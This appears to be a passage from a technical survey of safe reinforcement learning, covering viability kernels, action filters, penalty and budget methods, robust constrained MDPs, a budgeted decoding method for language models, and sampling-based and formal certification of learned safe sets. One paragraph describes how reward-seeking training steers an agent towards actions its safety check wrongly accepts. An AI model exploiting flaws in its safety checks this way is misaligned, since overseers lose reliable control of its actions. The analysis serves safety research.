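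A learning algorithm has to apply the restriction both when it chooses an action and when it estimates an action's value. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action as its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the agent takes only viable actions but the estimate uses the maximum over all actions, that maximum includes actions the agent never tries. The braking car at (6, 4), for example, never keeps its speed, so the estimate for that action stays at its initial value. If this initial value is high, it inflates the estimates for every state that leads to (6, 4).

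### Working out the viable actions by trial

An agent that starts without a kernel can compile the list of permitted actions as it goes. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, study tasks with finitely many states and H steps per episode. Each state has an unknown cost c(s) between 0 and 1, which the agent observes with some noise, and the state is unsafe if the cost exceeds a threshold τ. The agent has to keep down the total violation,

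Σ max { 0, c(sₜ) − τ },

over all steps of all episodes. A cheap step cannot make up for an expensive one.

The algorithm begins by treating every action as safe. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It marks a state as unsafe if even a cautiously low estimate of its cost exceeds τ.
2. It works backwards from the last step and marks a state as doomed if every action there has at least once led to a marked state. This is the deletion procedure, applied to the transitions seen so far.
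3. It picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among the actions that remain, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

In a state marked as doomed, no action is certain to avoid danger, so the agent ignores safety and takes the action with the highest estimated reward. This can lead to avoidable failures, because some actions from states outside the kernel are far more likely to fail than others.

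With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T steps in total, the violation is at most of order √(ST) + S²AH², ignoring logarithms. The first term comes from uncertainty about the costs. The second comes from transitions the agent has not seen before. There are S²AH combinations of step, state, action and next state, each can be new only once, and each new one can cause violations in at most one episode. If every unsafe state exceeds τ by at least some fixed gap, S/gap replaces the first term and the total violation stays bounded however large T becomes. The reward lost relative to the best safe policy also grows only with √T.

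These bounds are weak early in training. For 100 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, the second term alone is 4 million. Each step can add at most 1 to the violation, so the bound is uninformative for the first 4 million steps. After 100 million steps, it limits the average violation to about 0.04 per step, ignoring constants.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that keeps its lost reward below a certain fraction of the maximum in every environment must incur a violation of order √(ST) in at least one. In their experiments, the algorithm's reward converged to that of the best safe policy, while algorithms designed for average limits converged to policies that still occasionally entered unsafe states.

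Viability does not depend on reward, so the agent can also explore before it has a task. A second algorithm does this, then produces a nearly optimal, nearly safe policy for whatever reward the designer specifies. The number of episodes it needs for an accuracy of ε grows as 1/ε². The safety requirement adds only a term that grows as 1/ε, which is a small share of the total when ε is small.

### Filtering proposed actions

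An agent that must not fail even while learning must be able to recognise viable actions from the start. A filter provides this ability without changing the learning algorithm. It passes on each proposed action that is viable and replaces any other with a fallback action.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a perfect filter φ by two properties that hold in every state of the kernel:

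- φ(s, a) is viable, whatever action a the agent proposes.
- φ(s, a) = a if a is already viable.

For the agent, the filter is part of the environment: proposing a brings the reward and the next state of φ(s, a). Oh and colleagues assume that runs start in the kernel, that rewards are bounded and that the environment does not change over time. They then prove three results:

- Every run stays in the kernel throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
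- An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment.
- A policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy.

The last result holds because the filter makes every policy safe and leaves viable actions alone. A filtered policy therefore can't earn more than the best safe policy. The best safe policy proposes only viable actions, so it earns as much with the filter as without it.

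The choice of fallback does not affect this optimum, since the agent can always propose the best viable action itself. Common fallbacks are the viable action closest to the proposed one and the action of a separate policy trained only to stay safe.

The trained policy is safe only together with its filter. At (6, 4), a perfect filter turns all three of the car's options into braking. All three then earn the same reward, so training doesn't teach the agent to choose braking, and without the filter it might accelerate into the wall. If a filter is added only after training, the policy hasn't learned to account for it and may keep attempting forbidden actions. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this happened and the repeated corrections made the system oscillate.

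Filtering lowers the best achievable reward if the filter rejects viable actions. Suppose the filter uses the cautious driver's set, d ≥ v(v + 1)/2. At (10, 4), it no longer lets the car keep its speed for one more step, and the best achievable reward falls from 9.05 to 7.81. The theorem's no-loss guarantee therefore applies only to a filter based on the full kernel.

#### Two filters for a simulated car

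Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a two-wheel-drive robot car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard simulator. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or crossing a wall, and in the other it had to drive fast along a circle inside a square wall. The car observes more than 40 numbers, far too many for a grid, so they trained a fallback policy and a safety value function with reinforcement learning. They used these in two ways:

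- The value-based filter accepts an action if the learned value function indicates that it is safe.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy. It accepts the action only if the car can then come to a safe stop within a fixed number of steps.

The rollout-based filter recorded no violations in either task across five training runs. It accepts an action only if a simulation shows that the fallback policy can then stop the car. A stopped car can stay where it is indefinitely. If the next proposed action fails the test, the car follows the stopping plan already simulated. This works even if the learned value function is wrong, as long as the simulation is accurate. Because the filter tests only this one fallback policy, it uses an inner approximation of the viability kernel.

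The value-based filter let some violations through because of errors in the network, but fewer than either unfiltered method produced. On the goal task, both filtered policies earned as much reward as an unfiltered policy whose runs ended at the first violation. On the circle task, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned faster and earned more reward than any other. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped because driving faster brings the car closer to the wall, so an unfiltered agent spends much of its training on runs that end badly.

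The count of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy, not the earlier, separate training in the simulator that produced the fallback policy and value function. A designer can reuse both for any number of tasks, as long as the car's dynamics and the forbidden states stay the same.

#### Learning the filter from a model

Eisele and colleagues remove the need for an accurate simulator. Their agent starts with some recorded data and a definition of failure, and repeats three stages:

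1. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state. Where the networks disagree, it treats the prediction as unreliable.
2. It trains a filter entirely on simulated runs. The filter has to keep the system away from both failures and unreliable predictions.
3. It trains a policy for the task and runs it in the real environment through the filter. The new data make more of the predictions reliable, so the next filter can be less strict.

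The filter divides the possible actions with a single straight cut. An action a, whose components lie between −1 and 1, passes if w·a ≥ β, and otherwise the filter substitutes the closest action that does pass. A network sets the cut by choosing a vector u of length less than 1, from which the filter calculates

w = u / ‖u‖ and β = (2‖u‖ − 1) ‖w‖₁.

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the components of w. The direction of u determines which side of the cut is allowed, and its length determines how much the filter rejects. With a single control, u = 0.75 allows only actions of at least 0.5, and u = −0.25 allows only actions of at most 0.5. During training, a small penalty on the length of u discourages unnecessary rejections. A single cut suits systems in which the control enters the equations of motion linearly, but it cannot describe a case where moderate actions are viable but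 both extremes are not.

Eisele and colleagues tested the method on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal and on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables and 6 controls. Over ten training runs on each, it caused at least 100 times fewer failures than any of three other methods, including PPO-Lagrangian. With this method, the cart failed at most once per run. Among the methods that accounted for safety, it earned the most reward on the cart and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker. A method that ignored safety earned more on both.

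The failure counts exclude the initial data, which all the methods received in some form. The walker also explored little beyond those data, and its reward soon stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues consider exploration in high-dimensional systems a limitation of the current method. Their finite-horizon kernel allows a small probability of failure, so failures could occur even with an exact filter.

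### Penalising failure instead of computing the kernel

A large penalty for entering a forbidden state requires no kernel, filter or special learning algorithm. Massiani and colleagues prove in *Safe Value Functions* that some finite penalty is enough, and they work out how large it has to be. They assume that transitions are deterministic, that rewards are bounded, and that an agent that can no longer avoid the forbidden states reaches one within some fixed number of steps N.

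Let R ≥ 0 be the largest reward per step outside the kernel and p the penalty. Once an agent has left the kernel, it can collect at most R(1 + γ + … + γᴺ) before it fails, and the penalty then costs it at least γᴺp. An agent that stays can earn at least V_min, the lowest value that the constrained optimum has anywhere in the kernel. Leaving the kernel is therefore never worthwhile if

R(1 + γ + … + γᴺ) − γᴺp + (r_out − r_in)/γ < V_min.

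The term in brackets accounts for the step on which the agent leaves the kernel. In it, r_out is the largest immediate reward for an unviable action and r_in is the smallest for a viable one. If p satisfies this inequality, optimal policies that start inside the kernel never incur the penalty, so its exact size does not affect their return from there.

For the braking car, which earns 1 per cell, suppose there is a top speed v. A doomed car then hits the wall within v − 1 steps. The largest reward per step is v, and a car standing against the wall earns nothing, so r_in and V_min are both zero. The formula gives these penalties, which are sufficient but may not be the smallest possible:

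| Top speed | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 40 | 315 |
| 10 | 116 | 197 | 20,470 |
| 20 | 465 | 1,465 | 42 million |

The penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure. Without a top speed, a car that can no longer avoid the wall can take arbitrarily long to reach it, so the theorem does not apply.

The required penalty also depends on the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. If the only reward is for reaching a stable orbit, any positive penalty is enough. If the satellite gets a reward of 1 whenever it is close to the right distance, at any speed, the penalty must be at least 111, because a satellite that is bound to crash can still collect the reward before it does. If high speed and thruster use reduce the reward, the penalty must be at least 136, since staying safe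 can then mean a large loss of reward.

Without a reward, the penalised value is zero in the kernel and negative outside it, so the method also recovers the kernel. But the negative values get closer to zero the farther a state is from failure, which makes the boundary as hard for a neural network to learn as the discounted one of El-Hajj and colleagues.

Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to random transitions, using the set of states from which the system can stay safe despite any disturbance. The penalty would then also have to be large enough to make up for failures being rare. If an action earns 1 more in reward than the alternatives and causes a failure at the next step once in 1,000 times, it stays attractive until p exceeds roughly 1,000/γ. It is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when a neural network approximates the value function.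 An agent trained this way also has to fail before the penalty can influence it.

#### Rewarding varied actions

The penalised optimum can run right along the kernel's edge, where a single disturbance is enough to cause a failure. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found that a common technique for encouraging exploration also keeps the agent away from the edge. The agent maximises

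E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + αH(sₜ) ) ],

where H(s) is the entropy of the policy in state s, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, and the temperature α ≥ 0 sets the weight of this bonus.

A safe policy chooses only among viable actions, so in a state with k of them its entropy is at most ln k. At speed 4, the braking car has one viable action when there are 6 to 9 free cells, two when there are 10 to 14, and three when there are 15 or more. The largest possible entropy bonus in these cases is 0, 0.69α and 1.10α, respectively. The objective also rewards future entropy, so the agent tends to avoid states that lead to few viable actions, and this tendency is stronger at higher temperatures.

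In this setting, the optimal policy gives every action some probability, including the unviable ones, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. But a large enough penalty reduces the probability of each unviable action below any chosen level. Above some finite penalty, the most likely action in every state is viable, so a designer can deploy a policy that always takes the most likely action.

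Higher temperatures require larger penalties. Suppose there are two actions and the unviable one is worth 10 less. At a temperature of α = 1, the policy chooses the unviable action about once in 22,000 times, but at α = 5 about once in eight.

The evidence that the most likely action also withstands disturbances comes from experiments. In one test, a pendulum earned reward for leaning towards 40 degrees, where its motor was too weak to hold it. Massiani and colleagues trained it without noise and then disturbed its actions. Policies trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances, but earned less reward. A hopping robot also became more robust, but it moved more slowly, and at high temperatures training sometimes produced a robot that stood still.

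### Changing the reward when the budget runs out

*Saute RL* applies the penalty idea to a cost budget that every run must stay within. The method adds the remaining budget b to the state. It leaves the reward unchanged while b ≥ 0 and replaces it with −n, for a large constant n, when b < 0.

The designer never computes the minimal required budget. An agent with some budget left, but not enough, will eventually receive the penalty −n, and the Bellman equation carries this loss back to the earlier choice that made it unavoidable. With an infinite penalty, any optimal policy with a finite expected cost respects the budget with probability one and is the best policy that does so. For finite n, the Bellman equation still holds, and the optimal values converge to those of the infinite case as n grows. But the optimal policies need not converge, so the guarantee does not cover the finite n that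 a computer has to use.

An intermediate n works best in practice. In a double-pendulum task with ordinary costs between 0 and 1, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of test runs over budget. Raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased the number again, probably because such large values destabilise training. On a simpler pendulum, no test run exceeded the budget when *Saute RL* was used with any of three learning algorithms, whereas some runs did with methods that limit average cost. On harder navigation tasks, a few *Saute RL* runs also exceeded the budget.

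Both parts of the method matter. In the double pendulum task, an agent trained without the change in reward behaved much like an unconstrained one. An agent without the budget in its state could not tell how much was left, so it stayed well below the limit and performed worse. Training with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 produced a single policy that worked for different budgets. The method does not protect against exceeding the budget during training, when the agent still has to learn the penalty for doing so.

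#### Budgets for language models

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same construction to control what a language model writes, without retraining the model. The state is the prompt, the text so far and the remaining budget. Each action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and a separate model scores the harmfulness of the text as a cost.

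InferenceGuard generates several possible continuations at a time and keeps the best. A small network, the critic, uses the language model's internal state and the remaining budget to predict whether the finished response will stay within budget and how helpful it will be. Continuations predicted to exceed the budget receive a large penalty. If no continuation is acceptable, the system samples again and excludes the tokens that appeared at the same positions in the failed attempts.

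The critic learns from responses that the original language model wrote by itself, so it estimates the feasible set of that one policy, not the viability kernel. The two sets could differ greatly because a language model can usually end its response at once. If ending adds no cost, every partial response with budget left is in the kernel, and the difficulty is finding a helpful response that stays within the limit.

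Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy with an infinite penalty stays within budget with probability one. InferenceGuard searches through a limited number of samples, so this guarantee does not apply to it. On test prompts from a standard safety dataset, 91.04% of responses stayed within budget when the underlying model was Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% did with Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained for safety. Both rates were the highest among the methods compared. However, the cost model determined which responses counted as within budget, and it may misjudge a response. The tests also did not cover deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers.

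### Spreading the budget over the remaining steps

A simpler rule also tracks the budget and checks every action, but does not test viability. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides the remaining budget b by the number of steps left, T − t, and allows an action only if its immediate cost satisfies

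c(s, a) ≤ b / (T − t).

The method lowers this cap further when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the proposed action exceeds the cap, a fallback action replaces it.

The agent stays within budget as long as it always has an action below the cap, because each step uses at most an equal share of what is left. But Tomashevskiy assumes that such an action exists in every state the agent reaches. When the constraint is to avoid a forbidden set, establishing this is the viability problem itself. Suppose the braking car's only cost is 1 for hitting the wall and its budget is zero. At (6, 4), keeping the speed costs nothing now and passes the test. Two steps later the car hits the wall even under full braking, and no action is below the cap.

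The rule can also reject the only viable action. For the ship leaving harbour with a budget of 5 and ten steps left, the cap is 0.5. The rule therefore rejects the sheltered route, which costs 2 at once but is certain to respect the budget, and allows the open route, which costs nothing at once but may lead to a cost of 10. A viability check accepts the sheltered route and rejects the open one because it compares the budget with every cost the action may lead to.

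The cap nevertheless worked well in simulated driving, reducing the average collision rate from 8.22% to 0.69% across four tasks with different traffic conditions. One likely reason is that the cost measured closeness to other vehicles or the edge of the road, so it rose before a collision became unavoidable and gave the fallback time to pick the action with the lowest predicted proximity risk. The experiments compared the method only with the same driving policy without a cap, so it is unclear whether the budget calculation helped more than a fixed safety distance would have. The detailed results also need some caution, because the same minimum distances appear under average changes in traffic in one table and under high changes in another.

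## What remains guaranteed when the kernel is learned

An agent stays safe forever if it starts in a controlled invariant set and takes only actions that are certain to keep it there. The proof requires every accepted action to meet this condition, so 99% is not enough. A learned system easily meets some of the proof's premises but rarely meets others.

| Premise | In a learned system |
|---|---|
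| The agent takes only actions that pass the check | Holds if a filter enforces the check and some action always passes |
| Every action that passes leads back into the set | Rarely known, because networks make errors |
| The list of possible next states is complete | Holds only if the data or the simulator include all of them |
| The remaining budget is exact | Holds if the agent observes every cost it incurs |
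| The cost function covers every harm that matters | Depends on the designer, and no amount of data can confirm it |
| The state contains everything that affects the future | Often fails when the agent relies on sensors |

The conditions under which the deletion procedure converges to the kernel matter less. Most models of physical systems meet them, although impacts can break continuity, and they are needed only to find the whole kernel. Any set that really is controlled invariant keeps the agent safe, even if it is much smaller than the kernel.

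### One wrong state

Suppose a network has learned the braking car's kernel correctly, except that it wrongly includes the state with 2 free cells and a speed of 4. At (6, 4), the check lets the driver keep the same speed, which leads to that state and makes a crash unavoidable. One wrong entry among millions is enough to cause a crash if the driver's route passes through it.

Wrongly excluding a state usually does less harm than wrongly including one. If the network wrongly excludes (20, 3), any car that would have gone there can choose a different speed and loses at most some reward. The exception is a state that another state depends on, as (6, 4) depends on (3, 3).

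A cautious threshold removes doomed states, but it can also remove the last viable action from states near the boundary. What happens in those states then depends on the fallback. The theorem of Wang and Zhang does not resolve this problem, because it assumes error bounds that training does not confirm. The theorem also covers only the learned sets, not the two separately trained networks that check actions at run time.

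### How far a wrong estimate can overshoot a budget

For a cost budget, one can calculate how much harm an error does. The bound below is not in the papers cited here, but it follows from the definitions in a few lines.

Assume that every action has a predictable result, that costs are not negative and that the agent tracks its remaining budget b exactly. The agent uses the test of Brahmanage and Kumar, but replaces Q* with an estimate Q̂ that is within ε of it for every state and action. An action passes if Q̂(s, a) ≤ b. If none passes, the agent takes the action with the lowest Q̂. Let t be the step at which it takes its last action that passes.

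1. The approved action satisfies Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) + ε ≤ bₜ + ε.
2. At every later step, the fallback's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best action, because its own estimate may be ε too low and the best action's ε too high.
3. These losses start at step t + 1. Discounted to step t, they add up to at most 2ε(γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ).
4. The discounted cost from step t onwards is therefore at most bₜ + ε + 2γε/(1 − γ) = bₜ + ε(1 + γ)/(1 − γ).

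By the telescoping sum, the agent has spent B − γᵗbₜ before step t. Its total cost is therefore at most

B + γᵗ ε(1 + γ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and t = 0, the overshoot can reach 19.9, almost 200 times the error in the estimate.

An example shows that the bound is tight. Suppose B = 5 and the only action at the start costs 5.1 but is estimated at 5.0, so it passes the check. From then on, the agent can wait at no cost or run a machine at a cost of 0.2 per step. If both actions are estimated at 0.1, each estimate is within 0.1 of the truth, and an agent that breaks the tie in favour of the machine runs it for ever. Its total discounted cost is 5.1 + 0.99 × 0.2/0.01 = 24.9.

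Almost all of this overshoot comes from the fallback. An agent that always finds an approved action never exceeds its budget, even if its estimates are wrong. Since Q* is never negative, each approval implies b ≥ −ε. The first n steps therefore cost at most B + γⁿε, and the γⁿε term goes to zero as n grows.

Adding a safety margin of ε to the check hardly helps, since it removes only the error in step 1 and lowers the bound from 19.9 to 19.8. A better approach is to fix one fallback policy in advance and estimate its cost instead of the least future cost. If this estimate is accurate to within ε, an approved action followed by the fallback costs at most bₜ + ε, and the overshoot is at most γᵗε, or 0.1 in the example. The rollout-based filter of Oh and colleagues works in a similar way. However, this check rejects actions that would be safe only if a better policy followed them.

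The analysis is harder when outcomes are random, because the soft rule calculates the next budget from V* and Q*. Errors in estimating V* and Q* therefore distort the budget as well as the check.

### Errors per state and failures per run

Papers on learned kernels usually report accuracy as a share of states, but a run passes through many states. Suppose the check has a 0.4% chance of accepting a non-viable action at each decision, about the rate at which Wang and Zhang's method accepted doomed states in the Dubins car test. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 200 decisions is

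1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

To bring this below 1%, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 20,000 decisions.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a network's errors tend to cluster in certain regions. For the same accuracy per state, the share of runs containing an error can be as low as 0.4%, if the errors all occur in the same few runs, or as high as 80%, if no run contains more than one.

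The agent's pursuit of reward can raise the figure. Forbidden shortcuts often earn more reward, so an agent that picks the best of the accepted actions has an incentive to pick the wrongly accepted ones. If a check wrongly permits acceleration in a few places, and speed earns reward, training will steer the car towards those places. But Massiani and colleagues showed that an error has no effect if it concerns an action that the controller would never prefer.

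### How little a clean test proves

Counting failures over repeated runs is a way to estimate an upper limit on a policy's failure rate without the theory. If the policy fails in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. For N = 60 and p = 4.9%, this chance is 5%, so 60 runs without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 5%. One failure among the 60 raises this limit to nearly 8%.

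If a policy completes N runs without a failure, the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/N. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million.

Many benchmark results come from only a few test runs per policy. Brahmanage and Kumar, like Wang and Zhang, test three trained policies per task for 20 episodes each. Each setting therefore has 60 runs, but only 20 of any one policy. If none of those 20 fails, the policy's failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to starting states and conditions like those in the test.

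### Planning for a wrong model

A kernel that is exact for the model can still be wrong for the real system. For example, Liniger and Lygeros's race cars left the track limits. A robust method plans for every model close to the estimated one.

In *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) develop this idea for tasks with H steps. They start from a nominal model, such as a simulator, and let an adversary replace its transition probabilities at every step with any others within a distance ρ. The agent must maximize its worst-case reward while keeping the worst-case expected total of a second quantity, called utility, at or above a required level. A limit on cost works the same way with the signs reversed. As with a cost budget, they add to the state the amount of utility, w, that the agent still has to collect.

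The agent needs this memory even when an ordinary CMDP would not require it. In one of their examples, the first move leads to one of two states with equal nominal probability. One state gives 1 unit of reward and the other gives 1 unit of utility. Both lead to the same final state, where the agent chooses 1 unit of either. The required utility is 1. An agent that remembers its path chooses whichever it is missing and ends every run with one unit of each. If the adversary can shift the first probabilities to 60:40, an agent without memory can guarantee an average reward of at most 0.8 while meeting the utility requirement.

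The result also depends on whether the adversary has a memory. For another policy that must collect 0.5, Ganguly and Ghosh show that the average is exactly 0.5 if the adversary must fix one model in advance, but falls to 0.45 if the adversary can react to what has happened and shift a probability to 60:40 either way. They assume the adversary can react, so their guarantees also hold for any single model within the distance.

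#### Per-step feasibility

Ganguly and Ghosh call a policy per-step feasible if, at every point the run can reach, the utility collected so far plus the worst-case expected remainder is at least the required total. They prove that two other conditions are equivalent:

- Every run that the adversary can produce reaches the required total.
- The run starts in a feasible region, and the agent takes only actions after which every possible next state lies in the next step's region.

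The regions are calculated backwards. After the last step, the region contains the states with w ≤ 0. At each earlier step, it contains the states in which some action leads into the next region whatever the adversary does. This gives the every-run kernel for H steps, and the second condition is the one-step condition.

The first equivalence holds because nothing remains to average at the end of a run, so the total collected by then must be enough. Conversely, if every run reaches the required total, so does every average over runs. For the second equivalence, suppose the agent takes an action that fails the test. The adversary can then move the agent to a state outside the next region and force a shortfall from there, whatever the agent does.

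The feasible regions depend on which next states are possible. Two of the three distances that Ganguly and Ghosh consider, the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences, allow only next states that are already possible in the nominal model, so the feasible regions are the same as without an adversary. Robustness under these divergences protects rewards and averages but adds nothing to a guarantee for every run. The third distance, total variation, lets the adversary send the agent to any state. The agent must then be able to reach the required total even after an arbitrary jump, which is impossible if some state offers too little utility.

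#### Masking actions or constraining the average

The obvious algorithm would mask, or forbid, all actions that fail the one-step test. Ganguly and Ghosh's algorithm, Robust Constrained Value Iteration (RCVI), instead chooses the mixture of actions with the highest worst-case reward among those whose worst-case average utility is sufficient. They compare the two approaches in an example with a required utility of 0.5 and a known model:

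- Action x leads with equal probability to state A, where the agent can collect 1 unit of utility and 1 of reward, or to state B, where it gets nothing.
- Action y leads to state C, which gives 1 unit of utility and no reward.

Masking forbids x because the agent might land in B, so the agent takes y and earns 0. The averaged constraint allows x, which yields a reward of 0.5 and an average of 0.5 units of utility, but half of the runs collect no utility. Masking earns less reward here because it enforces a stricter limit, so the lower reward is not a flaw when the limit must hold in every run.

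#### The sample bound

RCVI learns the nominal model by sampling from a simulator. With total variation distance, it needs on the order of

|S||A|H⁵/ε²

samples, ignoring logarithms. Suppose at least one policy is per-step feasible. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case average utility falls short by at most ε, and the worst-case reward is at most ε below that of the best per-step feasible policy. The chi-squared divergence adds a factor of about 4/ρ² when ρ is small. The Kullback–Leibler divergence adds 1/(ρ²ζ²), where ζ is the smallest positive transition probability.

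For 6 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the basic formula gives 120 million samples, ignoring constant factors. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ρ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.1, the number is 40,000 times larger.

The guarantee compares the reward with that of policies that are safe on every run, but it measures the violation only on average. If the possible next states are known, masking ensures that every run reaches the required total, and the same reward guarantee holds.

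Ganguly and Ghosh tested RCVI on two small tasks with cost limits and sometimes reversed the transition probabilities. RCVI's average cost was 4.41 under a limit of 4.5 on one task and 14.96 under a limit of 15 on the other. Four earlier robust methods exceeded both limits, with costs between 6.0 and 11.5 on the first task and between 19.8 and 24.1 on the second. Ganguly and Ghosh deliberately set these limits too low for methods without memory to meet, and all the methods met looser limits.

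#### Missing a rare outcome

Masking requires a complete list of possible next states, and data can miss a rare one. The recursion of Castellano and colleagues takes a maximum over those states, so leaving one out can make the minimal required budget too low but never too high.

For the ship leaving harbour, the open route leads to the congested lane once in 1,000 departures. The chance that a record of 1,000 departures doesn't include this outcome is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the record doesn't include it, the calculated requirement for the open route drops from 9 to 0, and a ship with a budget of 5 takes that route every time. Each voyage then has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of overspending, but over 1,000 voyages the chance of at least one overspend is 63%.

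Under an average limit, the same gap in the data hardly matters, because it only lowers the estimated cost from 0.009 to 0. Ganguly and Ghosh give this as one reason for constraining the average, which requires only estimated values, not a list of outcomes.

### Certifying a learned set by sampling

A designer can also train the networks first and examine the result afterwards. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw N random states from a learned safe set, simulate the learned safety policy from each one and count the k runs that fail within a time limit. They then choose ε so that

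Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i = 0, …, k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. With probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the sample, at most a share ε of the set is doomed. For k = 0 the sum is (1 − ε)ᴺ, as for the 60 clean test runs.

Lin and Bansal derive this result in two ways. Scenario optimisation replaces a requirement on all possible cases with the same requirement on a random sample. Conformal prediction uses the ranking of errors in a sample to bound the next error. They prove that the two methods give the same guarantee. The conformal version also gives the full distribution of the safe share of the set, which is Beta(N − k, k + 1).

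They applied the method to three cars that must not collide, a system with nine state variables. In one sample, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, so they could certify with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set is safe. When they tolerated more failures, lowering the certified share from 99.999% to 99.974%, the certified set grew by 45%. For a rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, no part of the original learned set reached a certified share of 99.99%. They obtained a usable set only after retraining the value function on simulated outcomes.

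This certificate covers whole runs, so the errors of 200 separate decisions do not accumulate. It holds only if the runs start at random in the set and follow the learned safety policy throughout. With a run-time filter, another policy proposes actions to obtain reward, so the states visited are not a random sample of the set and may lie mostly in its unsafe fraction ε.

*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) gives a similar certificate. It bounds the probability that a state is doomed given that its learned value exceeds δ, and then lowers every value by δ. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) uses conformal prediction to bound how far a state's learned value may differ from the safety the learned policy actually achieves there. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares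 scenario optimisation and conformal prediction with the simpler holdout method, which evaluates a finished set on separate test samples.

#### A certificate that grows at run time

Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, certify states from which a drone can reach a goal without breaking a constraint on the way. They sample pairs of nearby starting states, apply the same controls to both and record the largest distance between the two runs at each step. They then subtract a corresponding safety margin from the learned policy's results and certify the states that still succeed. The number of pairs they need is

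N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/β) + d),

where d is the number of quantities they fit to the sample. For d = 1, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, this is 1,582.

The guarantee differs in form from Lin and Bansal's. With confidence 1 − β, the probability is at most ε that, in a random pair of states, the method certifies the first but no policy can succeed from the second. This bound is a share of all sampled pairs rather than of certified pairs. If the method certifies only 10% of the space, ε = 1% allows up to one in ten certified cases to be wrong.

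The proof also has a gap. It bounds the distance at each step separately, but the certificate requires all the bounds to hold at once. Fitting the bounds jointly, with d equal to the number of bounds, closes the gap. For 21 bounds, this increases the required sample from 1,582 to 5,582 pairs.

When the drone leaves the certified region, the system samples states in a ball around the nearest point on the region's boundary and simulates the learned policy from each. It shrinks the ball until no run from a fresh sample fails. Inside this ball, the drone may continue to use the learned policy. Outside both the ball and the certified region, a model-based controller takes over and steers the drone back. Smith and colleagues report higher success rates than baseline methods in simulated races with 12 state variables. They treat only the last sample as the test and leave a certificate for the whole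 adaptive procedure to future work.

#### Rare states in thin regions

Even a small share of bad states can form a long, thin strip across the agent's path. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study how many samples it takes to exclude such gaps. They consider forward reachable sets (the states a system without control inputs can be in at time T) rather than viability kernels, but the geometric difficulty is similar.

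Their goal is an estimated set whose largest distance from the true one, in either direction, is at most r. For a system with n state variables, they prove that any method based on independent random samples fails with probability greater than δ on some system if it uses fewer than

e^(nLT) Rⁿ / (2ⁿ⁺¹ rⁿ) × ln(1/(2δ))

samples. Here R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set, and L limits how fast nearby runs can separate. For r = R/10, LT = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 7 million samples with 6 variables and 46 trillion with 12. In their experiments, choosing the samples cleverly reduced the error but did not change how the problem scaled with dimension.

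### Proving that a learned set is controlled invariant

Formal verification avoids sampling by checking every state. It usually works with a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive inside a set of safe states and negative outside it. At every state in the set, some available control must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. At the boundary h = 0, so h must not decrease there. This is the tangent condition in another form, and it makes the set controlled invariant. The set need not be the whole kernel.

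In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) check this condition when h is a neural network. They divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. On each simplex, they compute linear upper and lower bounds for the network, its slope and the system's equations of motion. If the bounds prove that the condition holds, the simplex passes. If they prove a violation, h is invalid. Otherwise, the program cuts the simplex in two along its longest edge and repeats the check on each half.

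They verified all six of their test networks. Two took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for an earlier solver. That solver ran out of time on two others. The hardest case took 36 minutes and used about 3 million pieces.

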